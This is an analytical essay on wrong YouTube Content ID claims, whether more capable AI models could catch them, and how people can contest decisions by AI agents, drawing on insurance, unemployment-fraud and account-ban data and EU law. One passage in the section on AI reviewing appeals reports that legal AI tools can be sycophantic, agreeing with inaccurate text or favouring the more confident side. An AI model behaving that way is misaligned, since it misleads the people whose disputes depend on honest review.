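Copyright owners think the American system already favours platforms. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its 2020 report on Section 512 that the balance Congress intended "has been tilted askew", a finding cited by ICLE, an American law and economics think tank. Platforms gained protection from lawsuits while piracy grew enormously. A platform is supposed to lose that protection if it ignores obvious signs of infringement, but ICLE partly blames the courts for interpreting this so narrowly that it adds almost nothing to the rule about actual knowledge of infringement. It wants the test to be what a reasonable person in the business would have realised, and it wants platforms to be required to take reasonable steps against infringement.

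Owners can fairly add that they bear most of the cost of finding infringements, and that they have only ten business days to start legal action after a counter notification. A musician with one popular song may be unable to afford a lawsuit and have to let an infringing video return. If she also risked damages for every honest mistake about fair use, she might stop sending notices. UMG could absorb that risk much more easily.

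These complaints are compatible with the uploaders'. The law can do too little for both a musician whose song is all over YouTube and a pianist whose own recording a label has claimed. Requiring platforms to do more against infringement would probably hurt the pianist unless the law also gave claimants a reason to be careful.

German law offers one way to do that without punishing difficult judgements. A claimant must compensate the user if it intentionally or negligently claims a public domain work, or someone else's work, as its own and has a platform block it. A claimant who does this repeatedly must also lose access to the blocking procedure for a time. Claimants can check whether Haydn's copyright has expired far more easily than they can predict a ruling on fair use, so the rule targets mistakes that are easy to avoid. The rule would not help Channel 781, whose opponent had made the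 recordings. It also applies to demands for blocking, whereas the claimants in the audit mostly took the advertising money instead.

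## Whether more capable AI would remove the errors

American law gives claimants little reason to check their claims carefully, but AI could do some of the checking for them. Content ID compares an upload with a reference file, whereas newer models can also read a video's transcript and look up who wrote a song. It is natural to expect wrong claims to become rare as models improve. The argument goes like this:

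1. Wrong claims come mainly from crude judgment by software.
2. More capable models judge better.
3. Platforms will use those models to check claims.
4. There will therefore be fewer wrong claims.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that the number of claims won't grow faster than their accuracy improves.

The first premise is only partly true. Arnórsson and colleagues conclude that the main constraints on Content ID "are not technological". They blame unverified rights data and YouTube's choices about who gets access and how much checking to do. I think this slightly understates the technical problem, because Content ID often mistook one classical recording for another. But even perfect matching wouldn't catch false registrations or forgotten licences. The optimist's best reply is that a capable model could check the claimant's data as well as the music.

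### Checking dates and names

The audit provides good evidence for that reply. The researchers used GPT-5 with web search to find out which of 630 early twentieth-century compositions were still in copyright in the United States. For each piece, the model had to look up facts such as where and when it was first published and whether anyone had renewed the registration. It then had to apply American law to those facts and state how confident it was in the result.

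GPT-5 produced an answer for every piece, at less than $0.50 each. The researchers compared its answers with two other methods: counting 95 years from publication, and reading the copyright notes in a public archive of scores. At least two methods produced an answer for 626 pieces, and the answers conflicted for only 25. Agreement among the three methods was 0.943, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 also did more than count years. Bohuslav Martinů's third cello sonata, published in 1957, counts as protected under the 95-year rule, but GPT-5 and the archive both classified it as public domain.

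Agreement between the methods doesn't prove that the answers were accurate, because the researchers had no definitive legal rulings to compare them with. They had also suggested the archive's page on the public domain to GPT-5 as a source, so the methods weren't fully independent.

YouTube could afford these checks. It would need to check each composition only once and could then store the date its copyright expires. Checking a million compositions would cost less than $500,000, compared with $1.25 billion for checking all 2.5 billion claims from 2025 at $0.50 each. YouTube says it has spent well over $100 million on its copyright tools.

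The researchers also used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to look for contradictions within claims. A claim to a composition includes the title of a reference recording and the name and writers of the composition. In 78 of the 122 false claims to compositions, the two descriptions conflicted, as when a claim on a piece by Haydn named Bartók as the composer. Another 38 claims consistently named the right piece, but it was out of copyright, so a date check should have caught them. These two checks could have flagged up to 116 of the 122 claims without anyone listening to the music. But the researchers looked for contradictions only in claims they already knew were wrong, so we don't know how many valid claims the contradiction check would flag.

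Neither check would help with the other 295 false claims, which were to recordings. The software can confuse a label's pianist with another even when the label's records are accurate. Fixing this would take a model that can tell apart two performances of the same piece. That seems achievable, since pianists differ in tempo and phrasing and rooms differ in sound, but the audit didn't test it.

### Judging fair use

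The evidence on fair use is much thinner. Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a tool for uploaders who want to know whether they have a fair use defence. They collected 209 American cases and used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract what the judges wrote about each of the four factors. When someone describes a new dispute, the tool ranks the earlier opinions by a weighted score:

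score = *a* × similarity of the text + *b* × influence among later opinions + *c* × authority of the court

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, and the user can adjust them. An ordinary text search finds cases with similar wording, while this search also favours cases that other courts rely on. The model then uses these cases to work through the four factors.

In preliminary tests, the tool retrieved more authoritative cases than an ordinary search did. No court had resolved the 20 complaints in the test set, so the tests couldn't show whether the tool's conclusions were right. *Fair Use Evaluation Tool*, by Chang, Wei and Wylonis, applies a similar idea directly to video. Their prototype gives GPT-4o eight frames to identify the original work, then ten frames and a transcript to score each fair use factor from 0 to 100. They don't report its accuracy either.

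*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) examines the related question of how to use language models to assess infringement under European law. Drawing on earlier research, it argues that a model judges more reliably when its instructions spell out the legal tests, split the question into smaller ones, and require a definite verdict with reasons. It cites earlier findings that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about the quality of responses more than 80 per cent of the time and scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Neither result shows how often a model would correctly judge infringement or fair use.

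Tests of AI in the role of a judge have been more discouraging. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models could consult precedents, which the human candidates could not, but none wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. The examiners thought the style was excellent, however, so an uploader who appealed to such a system might receive a polished rejection that is legally wrong. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested 16 models using a collection of 177,100 case descriptions and found widespread inconsistency and bias.

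All these tests used models that have since been overtaken, so the results are a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. But greater legal skill would not remove some of the difficulties. A model can't read a licence that nobody has shown it, and a video contains little evidence of its effect on the market for the original. Judges also disagree about fair use, so the close cases may have no clear answer.

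A model could improve on Content ID without judging fair use as well as a court does, because Content ID normally doesn't consider fair use at all. The law school panel on "Blurred Lines" was an easy case, because its transcript would have shown music experts explaining short clips. A model that recognised only cases this obvious would still spare some uploaders from disputing a claim.

### Finding rare errors

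A reviewer can have impressive accuracy and still be nearly useless. *Predicting the Court* tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 could predict every argued case in the US Supreme Court's October 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy about individual justices reflected how those justices usually line up, not the legal details of the case.

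The same problem is more extreme for Content ID. If 1.7 per cent of claims are wrong, the lower of the audit's two illustrative estimates, a reviewer that approved every claim would be right 98.3 per cent of the time but catch no errors.

Suppose instead that a model catches 90 per cent of wrong claims and mistakenly releases 5 per cent of correct ones. The results depend heavily on which claims it reviews. The second column below assumes, for illustration, that half of disputed claims are wrong:

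| | All claims in 2025 | Disputed claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 2.5 billion | 12.8 million |
| Share that are wrong | 1.7% | 50% |
| Wrong claims released | 38 million | 5.8 million |
| Correct claims released by mistake | 123 million | 0.3 million |

If the model reviewed every claim, it would release about three correct claims for every wrong one, and copyright owners would have good reason to object. If it reviewed only disputed claims, it would release about 18 wrong claims for every correct one, but it would not help people who never dispute.

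Narrow factual checks avoid this trade-off. A model will sometimes misjudge whether a video essay is fair use, but it should almost never be wrong about whether Haydn died more than 70 years ago. YouTube could therefore apply date checks to every claim and save the harder judgments for disputes.

### Whether platforms would use better models

YouTube could have prevented many claims on very old music without any AI by requiring claimants to enter the copyright's expiry date. It doesn't require this, which suggests that a lack of capable software isn't the main obstacle. In an economic model by Arnórsson and colleagues, a platform that maximises its own payoff typically spends too little on data quality, even if wrong claims result. YouTube would pay for the checks, but uploaders would get most of the benefit.

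YouTube may still use better models, since a check that costs a few cents is easier to justify than one that requires a lawyer, and fewer disputes would save claimants time. But so far, one of its most visible uses of generative AI for claims has been the song replacement tool, which clears a claim without anyone checking whether the claim was valid.

Claimants can also use AI. The company that had Samantha Shokin's folk song removed sells a tool that files takedowns automatically, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Anyone who generates thousands of tracks with AI has thousands of works that an innocent upload might resemble. Notices take little effort to produce, as shown by the billions that Google Search receives each year.

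Growth in claims can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If the number of claims grows by a factor of *g*, the share that are wrong must fall by more than 1 − 1/*g* for the number of wrong claims to fall. An average half-year in 2025 had 73 per cent more claims than the first half of 2021, so the share that were wrong would have had to fall by 42 per cent to keep the number of wrong claims the same.

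In December 2026, YouTube announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). This removes one reason to upload such tracks in bulk, but Content ID claims mostly redirect advertising money, which is a separate source of income.

### AI as the reviewer of appeals

YouTube already uses models trained on human reviewers' past decisions to process many removal requests. These models will tend to reproduce the reviewers' habits along with their skill, so if the reviewers accepted claimants' assertions too readily, the models probably will too.

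Some creators suspect that YouTube has automated appeals as well. *Convicted in Five Minutes*, by the blogger rawveg, describes an animation channel with 650,000 subscribers that disappeared in November 2025. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, recalls reports from that month that YouTube was rejecting appeals within minutes, which led creators to challenge its claim that people review them. The complaints were about closed channels, not Content ID disputes, which claimants decide.

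A person can dismiss a simple case in a few minutes, so a quick rejection doesn't prove that software made the decision. But it also doesn't show that anyone considered the appeal properly. YouTube could address the suspicion by publishing the share of appeals that people review and how long they typically spend on each.

A second model can correct the first one's mistakes only if it has better judgment or better evidence. If Content ID wrongly matches two recordings, a model that compares audio more accurately could catch the error. If a claimant has registered someone else's song, a model given only the registration will probably approve the claim, however capable it is. It would need other evidence, such as the uploader's licence or an independent record of who released the song. Ho and colleagues also list sycophancy, a tendency to agree with a text even when it is inaccurate, among the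 known weaknesses of legal AI tools. A reviewing model with this weakness might favour whichever side sounded more confident.

Claimants could also automate their side of disputes, which could leave uploaders worse off. Many uploaders currently win because the claimant never answers, and they would lose that protection if a cheap AI agent answered every dispute on time. Losing it would be fair where the claim was correct, but an agent relying on the claimant's own faulty records would also uphold wrong claims.

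Uploaders might gain more from AI advice. A pianist who doesn't know that she owns the rights in her performance of Bach could have a model explain the rule and draft the dispute in a minute. This would help with two of the likely reasons people don't dispute claims, lack of knowledge and lack of time. She would still risk a strike if she appealed.

### Claims on faces and voices

YouTube now runs a similar system for people's faces. Social Media Today reports that it opened to all users over 18 in May 2026. To sign up, a user provides a government-issued ID and a short video of their face. Software then scans new uploads for that face. YouTube says the system works "similarly to Content ID". The user reviews the matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video. To qualify for removal under YouTube's privacy guidelines, the video should show a realistic likeness that someone has altered or generated.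 A likeness claim can block a video completely.

In August 2026, YouTube announced four grounds on which an uploader can dispute such a claim:

- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody or satire, or is in the public interest.
- Nobody altered the footage or made it with AI.
- The person doesn't appear in the video.

This design is better than Content ID in several ways. Claimants must prove who they are, and someone looks at each match before requesting removal. YouTube then decides whether to grant the request, instead of leaving the decision to the claimant. A likeness claim also brings no strike, so disputing one should be less frightening.

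The uploader still has some of the same problems. A blocked video earns nothing, and there is no option to share its revenue with the person shown. As Rijo points out, the announcement didn't specify a timetable for reviewing disputes, whether people review all of them, or how many succeed.

Better models would help more with some of these disputes than others. More accurate face recognition should reduce claims against videos in which the person doesn't appear. But even a very accurate model couldn't establish consent that exists only in a private contract, and recognizing parody requires the same kind of judgment as deciding fair use. Real footage could become harder to tell from fake, because the tools that generate fake video are improving too. YouTube warns that the system may already show people genuine footage of themselves.

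Software that looks for AI-made content can also harm people who didn't use AI in the way the platform objects to. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views in a campaign against low-quality AI video. Creators who never show their faces complained that the campaign was penalising them too.

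In December 2026, YouTube began extending likeness detection to singing voices. When the software finds an AI imitation, the artist can request its removal or leave it up. This gives singers a useful defence against deceptive copies. It may also create a new kind of false positive if a human singer who sounds like a star has to convince YouTube that the voice is real.

### What better models would leave in place

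More capable AI would make deliberate fraud harder in some cases. A model with web search might have found the real artists behind some of the songs MediaMuv claimed, including one from 1979. It would have more trouble with a song that isn't mentioned anywhere online, and fraudsters can also use AI to produce more convincing documents.

More capable AI would not fix penalties that are out of proportion to the infringement, because those come from the platform's rules. The penalties could even get worse while the matching improves. Landa (2026), in *The current reality of rights management and Content ID on YouTube*, argues that copyright owners are turning from claims to strikes because claimed Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, earn them nothing. Landa co-founded a rights management company and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence of a trend. But the reasoning makes sense, since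 an owner who can't earn money from a video has less reason to leave it up. An uploader could then lose a channel over clips that would once have cost them only some advertising money, even if the software identified the clips correctly in both cases.

The argument that more capable AI would remove the errors is therefore strongest for claims on works whose copyright has expired, recordings mistaken for others and obvious fair uses, and weaker for close fair use cases, private licences and false registrations that no public record contradicts.

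## Contesting the decisions of AI agents

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in several steps and acts on the results, for example by sending messages, moving money or closing accounts. Suppose a letting company uses one to screen prospective tenants. The agent searches court records, finds an eviction under the name Maria Lopez, and rejects a different Maria Lopez. She gets an email saying the flat has gone to someone else.

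Her position is much like that of a pianist whose recording Content ID has mistaken for a record label's. The software matched her to the wrong record, and nobody checked before the decision took effect. The argument that copyright enforcement is a warning about such agents has five premises:

1. An agent makes decisions cheaply, so it makes a great many of them.
2. Its mistakes fall on people who did not choose it.
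3. Few of those people contest the mistakes.
4. The operator therefore sees few of its errors.
5. An operator that sees few errors, and pays for few of them, has little reason to prevent them.

If all five are true, wrong decisions will continue even where the operator could easily prevent them, as YouTube could by asking claimants when a copyright expires. Better models alone would not solve this, because the problem comes from incentives.

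### Objections to the premises

Running an agent costs more than comparing audio fingerprints, and some agents will make only a few decisions a day. But an agent that reads a rental application for a few cents replaces half an hour of an employee's time, so the number of decisions will probably grow. That growth isn't bad in itself, because checking decisions can be cheap too. An operator could, for instance, have the agent compare dates of birth before it rejects anyone. And a single correction can fix a mistake that software has repeated ten thousand times.

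Many agents also work for the person harmed by their mistakes. A traveller whose agent books a flight to the wrong airport will notice, complain and perhaps switch to a competitor. The copyright case has little relevance to agents like that. It is more relevant when an agent acts on an outsider such as Lopez, who isn't the letting company's customer and had no say in its software. Uploaders are in between, because they chose YouTube but not the companies that claim their videos.

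The stakes differ too. A wrong claim on a hobbyist's video may cost a few dollars, while a wrong decision about a home, a job or an operation can do far more harm, so people have more reason to contest it. But they can only contest a decision they know about. YouTube emails an uploader when a claim arrives, whereas Lopez has no idea that software rejected her or why. Her loss is also harder to reverse, which discourages people from contesting it. YouTube can restore a video, but by the time Lopez has proved that the eviction wasn't hers, someone else will be living in the flat.

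An operator can learn about its errors without waiting for complaints, because agents can log their searches and messages. A reviewer who read the log in this case would soon see that the agent had never compared dates of birth. An operator that sees few errors has therefore chosen not to look for them, and the last premise of the argument is meant to explain that choice.

The strength of that last premise depends on who gains from a mistake. Content ID gives claimants advertising money from wrong claims, and YouTube takes a share. The letting company gains nothing by turning away a good tenant, but with 20 applicants for each flat, it loses almost nothing either. A health insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses treatment, while a software company loses subscription income when it wrongly bans a paying customer.

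Legal duties can change these incentives. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening company's report must tell them so, and the screening company must normally investigate a dispute within 30 days. It is less clear that the Act would help Lopez, because the landlord's own agent ran the search.

### Three other systems

Decisions about health insurance, unemployment benefits and account bans by AI developers can be used to test the argument outside copyright. Some of these decisions did not involve AI, so they show how people respond to decisions made in large numbers, but not how well AI agents make them.

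Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that Americans, most of them over 65, can choose in place of the government's own Medicare coverage. For many expensive treatments, the insurer must give approval in advance. The health policy organisation KFF analysed the insurers' figures in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses, most recently in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The table sets both beside YouTube's figures:

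| Decisions | Number | Contested | Contests that succeeded | Reversed, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims, 2025 | 2.5 billion | 0.5% | 67% | 0.35% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 81% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare denials, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 29% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic bans, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 3.6% | 3% | 0.12% |
| Anthropic bans, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5% | 11% | 0.37% |

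Patients and their doctors contested Medicare Advantage denials more than 20 times as often as uploaders disputed claims, which supports the objection about stakes. Even so, nearly nine in ten denials went unchallenged. The same calculation as for Content ID gives an error rate of 9.3 per cent if every wrongly denied patient appealed and won, and 37 per cent if only one in four did. KFF cautions that some denials may have been reversed because the first request lacked the right documents, so the original denial may have been reasonable at the time.

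These insurers see many of their errors, since they reversed about 380,000 denials in 2024 alone. The government also collects each insurer's figures, and when an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer. Yet in every year from 2019 to 2024, more than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded. If insurers were learning from reversals to decide better the first time, one might expect that share to fall. The argument is therefore wrong about why errors persist in this system, where insurers see plenty of errors but have too little reason to prevent them.

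In traditional Medicare, where the government pays for treatment directly, only 29 per cent of appeals succeeded in 2022. The gap between this rate and that of the private insurers could arise because payers that profit from refusing are quicker to refuse, but profit may not explain it, since traditional Medicare required approval for only a few kinds of service and refused a larger share of requests. Among the private insurers, success rates ranged from 51 per cent at Kaiser to 95.5 per cent at Centene.

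Michigan's unemployment fraud software, MiDAS, is a more extreme case. From October 2013, it compared people's statements to the state's unemployment agency with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the person a questionnaire. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, plus repayment and interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

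The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015. It reviewed about 40,000 of them and concluded that 85 per cent were wrong. Employees had been involved in about 22,600 other findings, of which 44 per cent were wrong. People had 30 days to appeal, but this didn't help anyone who hadn't seen the notice. Counting appeals could not have revealed such a high error rate, so finding it required a review of the cases themselves.

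The Michigan case also shows how high stakes can limit the damage. The fully automated findings lasted about two years, because people who had lost wages and tax refunds found lawyers and journalists to take up their cases. The state's constitution also applied, since a government agency had made the decisions. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the victims to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A wrong Content ID claim rarely costs enough to attract a lawyer, and YouTube is a private company, so its users can't bring the same constitutional claims.

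Account bans only partly fit the argument. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy and signing up from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban. Banned users can log in and fill out an appeal form. Few do, and unlike uploaders and patients who appeal, most of them lose. This could be because most bans are correct and spammers risk nothing by appealing, or because the company is reviewing its own decisions, and the figures fit both explanations.

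In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, but the number of reversals rose almost 25-fold, from 1,700 to 42,000. A larger share of the bans may have been wrong, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse them. The appeal rate did not reflect this change. It stayed at about 3.3 per cent, which was also the rate in late 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

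Across these systems, people leave most decisions uncontested, even when a lot is at stake. Outcomes for those who do object vary greatly between systems, and success rates are not high in all of them.

### The legal right to contest a decision

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process protects people only against the government, so it could help the people MiDAS accused but not Lopez. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, argues that Americans should have an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest important AI decisions, in addition to rules that regulate whole systems in advance. The paper uses the takedown procedure as one of its examples. Urban also led the study that found many takedown requests questionable.

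Laws that let people contest decisions differ in two respects. They can set out each step in detail or only state a general standard, and they can give people only a procedure or also say what people are entitled to. American takedown law is detailed, but its record shows that a detailed procedure can still leave people with little protection.

The European Union's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company may not subject someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, she can still give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

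Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 more useful. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The ruling addresses a problem that also arises in copyright enforcement, where YouTube and the claimant can each say the other is responsible. It should also make it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having a second company act on its agent's recommendations.

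The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data, and that handing over an algorithm would not be enough. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see. With such an explanation, Lopez would have learned that the eviction was someone else's.

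In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with listed exceptions and says the Commission wants to move away from the ban. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and that talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own. For now, Article 22 applies as before.

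The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in decisions that significantly affect a person. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, but the list includes neither copyright enforcement nor tenant screening. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right applies even if a person made the final decision with the help of AI. It doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision changed.

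It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for Annex III uses as 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. A company could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. A rejected job applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

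Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that the delay could leave some sensitive uses permanently outside the Act. AI products change often, so many will probably come under it eventually, but companies that want to avoid complying now have a reason not to make significant changes to their old systems.

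### What the failures suggest about design

Many wrong copyright claims began with information that nobody had checked, such as Bartók's name on a piece by Haydn. Before an agent takes something away from a person, it should confirm the facts behind the decision, using a second source where possible, and record where each fact came from. For Lopez, a date of birth would have been enough. These checks won't stop a skilled forger, as MediaMuv's documents showed, and they slow the agent down. They are most worthwhile for facts that are easy to check and would change the decision.

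A penalty should also wait until the person has had a chance to respond. YouTube comes close to this when it holds disputed advertising money, but an uploader can file a counter notification only after the video is removed and the strike is issued. Under American credit card law, by contrast, a cardholder who disputes a billing error can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. The company must finish within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. Employers who use background checks must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. A letting agent could do the same and give the applicant a day to reply.

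Some decisions can't wait for human review. If an agent sees someone emptying a stranger's bank account, it should freeze the account at once. The operator could then have a person review the freeze within hours, and the freeze could lapse if nobody did. YouTube already has a similar rule, under which a claim expires if the claimant doesn't respond.

Whoever decides an appeal should not benefit from the original decision. Content ID violates this principle by letting the claimant rule on both the dispute and the appeal. A company reviewing its own agent has a weaker conflict of interest than a claimant, particularly if it loses customers over mistakes, but it still has to admit that it was wrong to reverse a decision. Review by a second AI model isn't independent if the same company chose the model and supplied all its evidence. The outside reviewer in Medicare Advantage shows that independent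 review is possible for large numbers of cases. In Fiala and Husovec's experiment, outside rulings also made people more willing to complain.

Wrong decisions should cost something to whoever profits from them. American copyright law punishes only claimants who knew that they were wrong, and it rarely reaches Content ID. An insurer that loses an appeal generally just pays for treatment it should have covered anyway. Let *s* be what an operator gains from an error that nobody corrects, *c* the share of errors that people contest successfully, and *f* a charge for each reversed decision. Errors stop being profitable when:

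*cf* ≥ (1 − *c*)*s*

If people successfully contest one error in ten, the charge must be at least nine times the gain. That is $27 for a wrong claim worth $3, which seems bearable, but $9,000 for a refused treatment worth $1,000. An insurer facing that charge might fight every appeal or approve treatments that patients don't need. A smaller charge would work if somebody else found more of the errors.

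Random audits also cover decisions that nobody contested, but they only work if the operator keeps good records. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) recommended that platforms record the criteria used and the system's confidence level for each automated decision that no human reviewed. It also recommended that they publish the number of appeals and reversals and make the appeal process simple enough to use without a lawyer.

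Someone outside the company should check the results. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, examined how technology companies count the reports of child sexual exploitation that they send to an American clearinghouse. The clearinghouse counts the same reports, so Grimm could compare the two totals. About half of the organisations surveyed published meaningful and reasonably accurate data, while the others published nothing or had severe data quality problems. Nobody keeps a second count of wrong Content ID claims or wrong account bans.

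### How many reviewers this would take

An agent that makes 10 million decisions a day and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong would make 50,000 errors a day. If the people affected contest 5 per cent of these errors, the operator would have 2,500 cases to review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 625 hours, or a full day's work for about 78 people.

That is a small staff for such a large system, but it leaves 47,500 errors a day uncorrected. It also assumes that nobody contests a correct decision. The number of reviewers changes a great deal with who comes forward:

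| Cases that people review | Reviews a day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of wrong decisions | 2,500 | 78 |
| All wrong decisions and no others | 50,000 | 1,563 |
| 5% of wrong decisions and 0.5% of correct ones | 52,250 | 1,633 |
| Every decision | 10 million | 312,500 |

In the third row, people with good cases are ten times as likely to object as everyone else, yet 95 per cent of the objections are unfounded because correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones. An operator can fairly say that its reviewers would spend most of their time on hopeless appeals. At $40 an hour, reviewing the appeals in that row would cost about $520,000 a day, or 5 cents per decision. A company could easily afford this for decisions about flats or insurance, but it would make little sense for a spam filter, because people can recover a misplaced message themselves.

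A random audit is much cheaper. Suppose the operator draws 10,000 decisions at random each month. With an error rate *p* and a sample of *n*, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* at 0.005 and *n* at 10,000, this comes to 0.14 percentage points, so the audit's estimate of the error rate would typically fall between 0.36 and 0.64 per cent. At 15 minutes each, the checks would occupy about 15 people for a month. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of decisions, so 10,000 checks would also be enough for a system as large as Content ID. If the operator relied on successful appeals instead, it would count 2,500 errors a day and estimate its error rate at 0.025 per cent, one twentieth of the true figure.

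The auditors have to be very accurate, however. If they mistakenly mark 1 per cent of correct decisions as wrong, an error rate of 0.5 per cent will look like 1.5 per cent. A second person should therefore check every apparent error, of which the sample would contain only about 150. A low average error rate can also hide a group that the system treats badly, as Content ID treats classical pianists. If a group receives one decision in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 will include only about ten of that group's decisions, so the auditors would need to draw extra cases from groups they have reason to worry about.

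An audit doesn't help Lopez unless her case is in the sample. It could help the next applicant if the auditors notice that the agent ignores dates of birth and the company fixes the problem. The auditors could also contact the people affected by the errors they find and ask whether they had objected, and if not, why.

Operators can reduce the number of hopeless appeals by making people do a little work first. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this on r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members, where volunteer moderators decide whether to lift bans. For four months, the researchers randomly assigned banned users who appealed either to the usual process or to one that began with a form about their past behaviour and their understanding of the rules. Moderators saw appeals from the second group only after the users had completed the form.

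About 70 per cent of the people who received the form gave up, including the senders of 91 per cent of the abusive appeals. But moderators granted roughly the same number of appeals in both groups. If a form had the same effect on the 52,250 daily objections in the example, the operator would need about 490 reviewers instead of 1,633.

The form may still have discouraged some people with good cases. It gave moderators more information, which may have led them to grant appeals they would otherwise have refused, and these could have offset the good appeals that people abandoned. A banned Reddit user also usually knows what he posted, while Lopez would struggle to answer questions about an eviction she had never heard of. Atreja and colleagues warn that friction can deter people with legitimate appeals.

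Their form has one clear advantage over YouTube's strikes as a way to discourage weak objections. It asked for information that the moderators needed anyway, so someone with a good case spent a few minutes making it stronger. The risk of a strike gives the reviewer no information, and it most deters the people with the most to lose, whether or not they are right.
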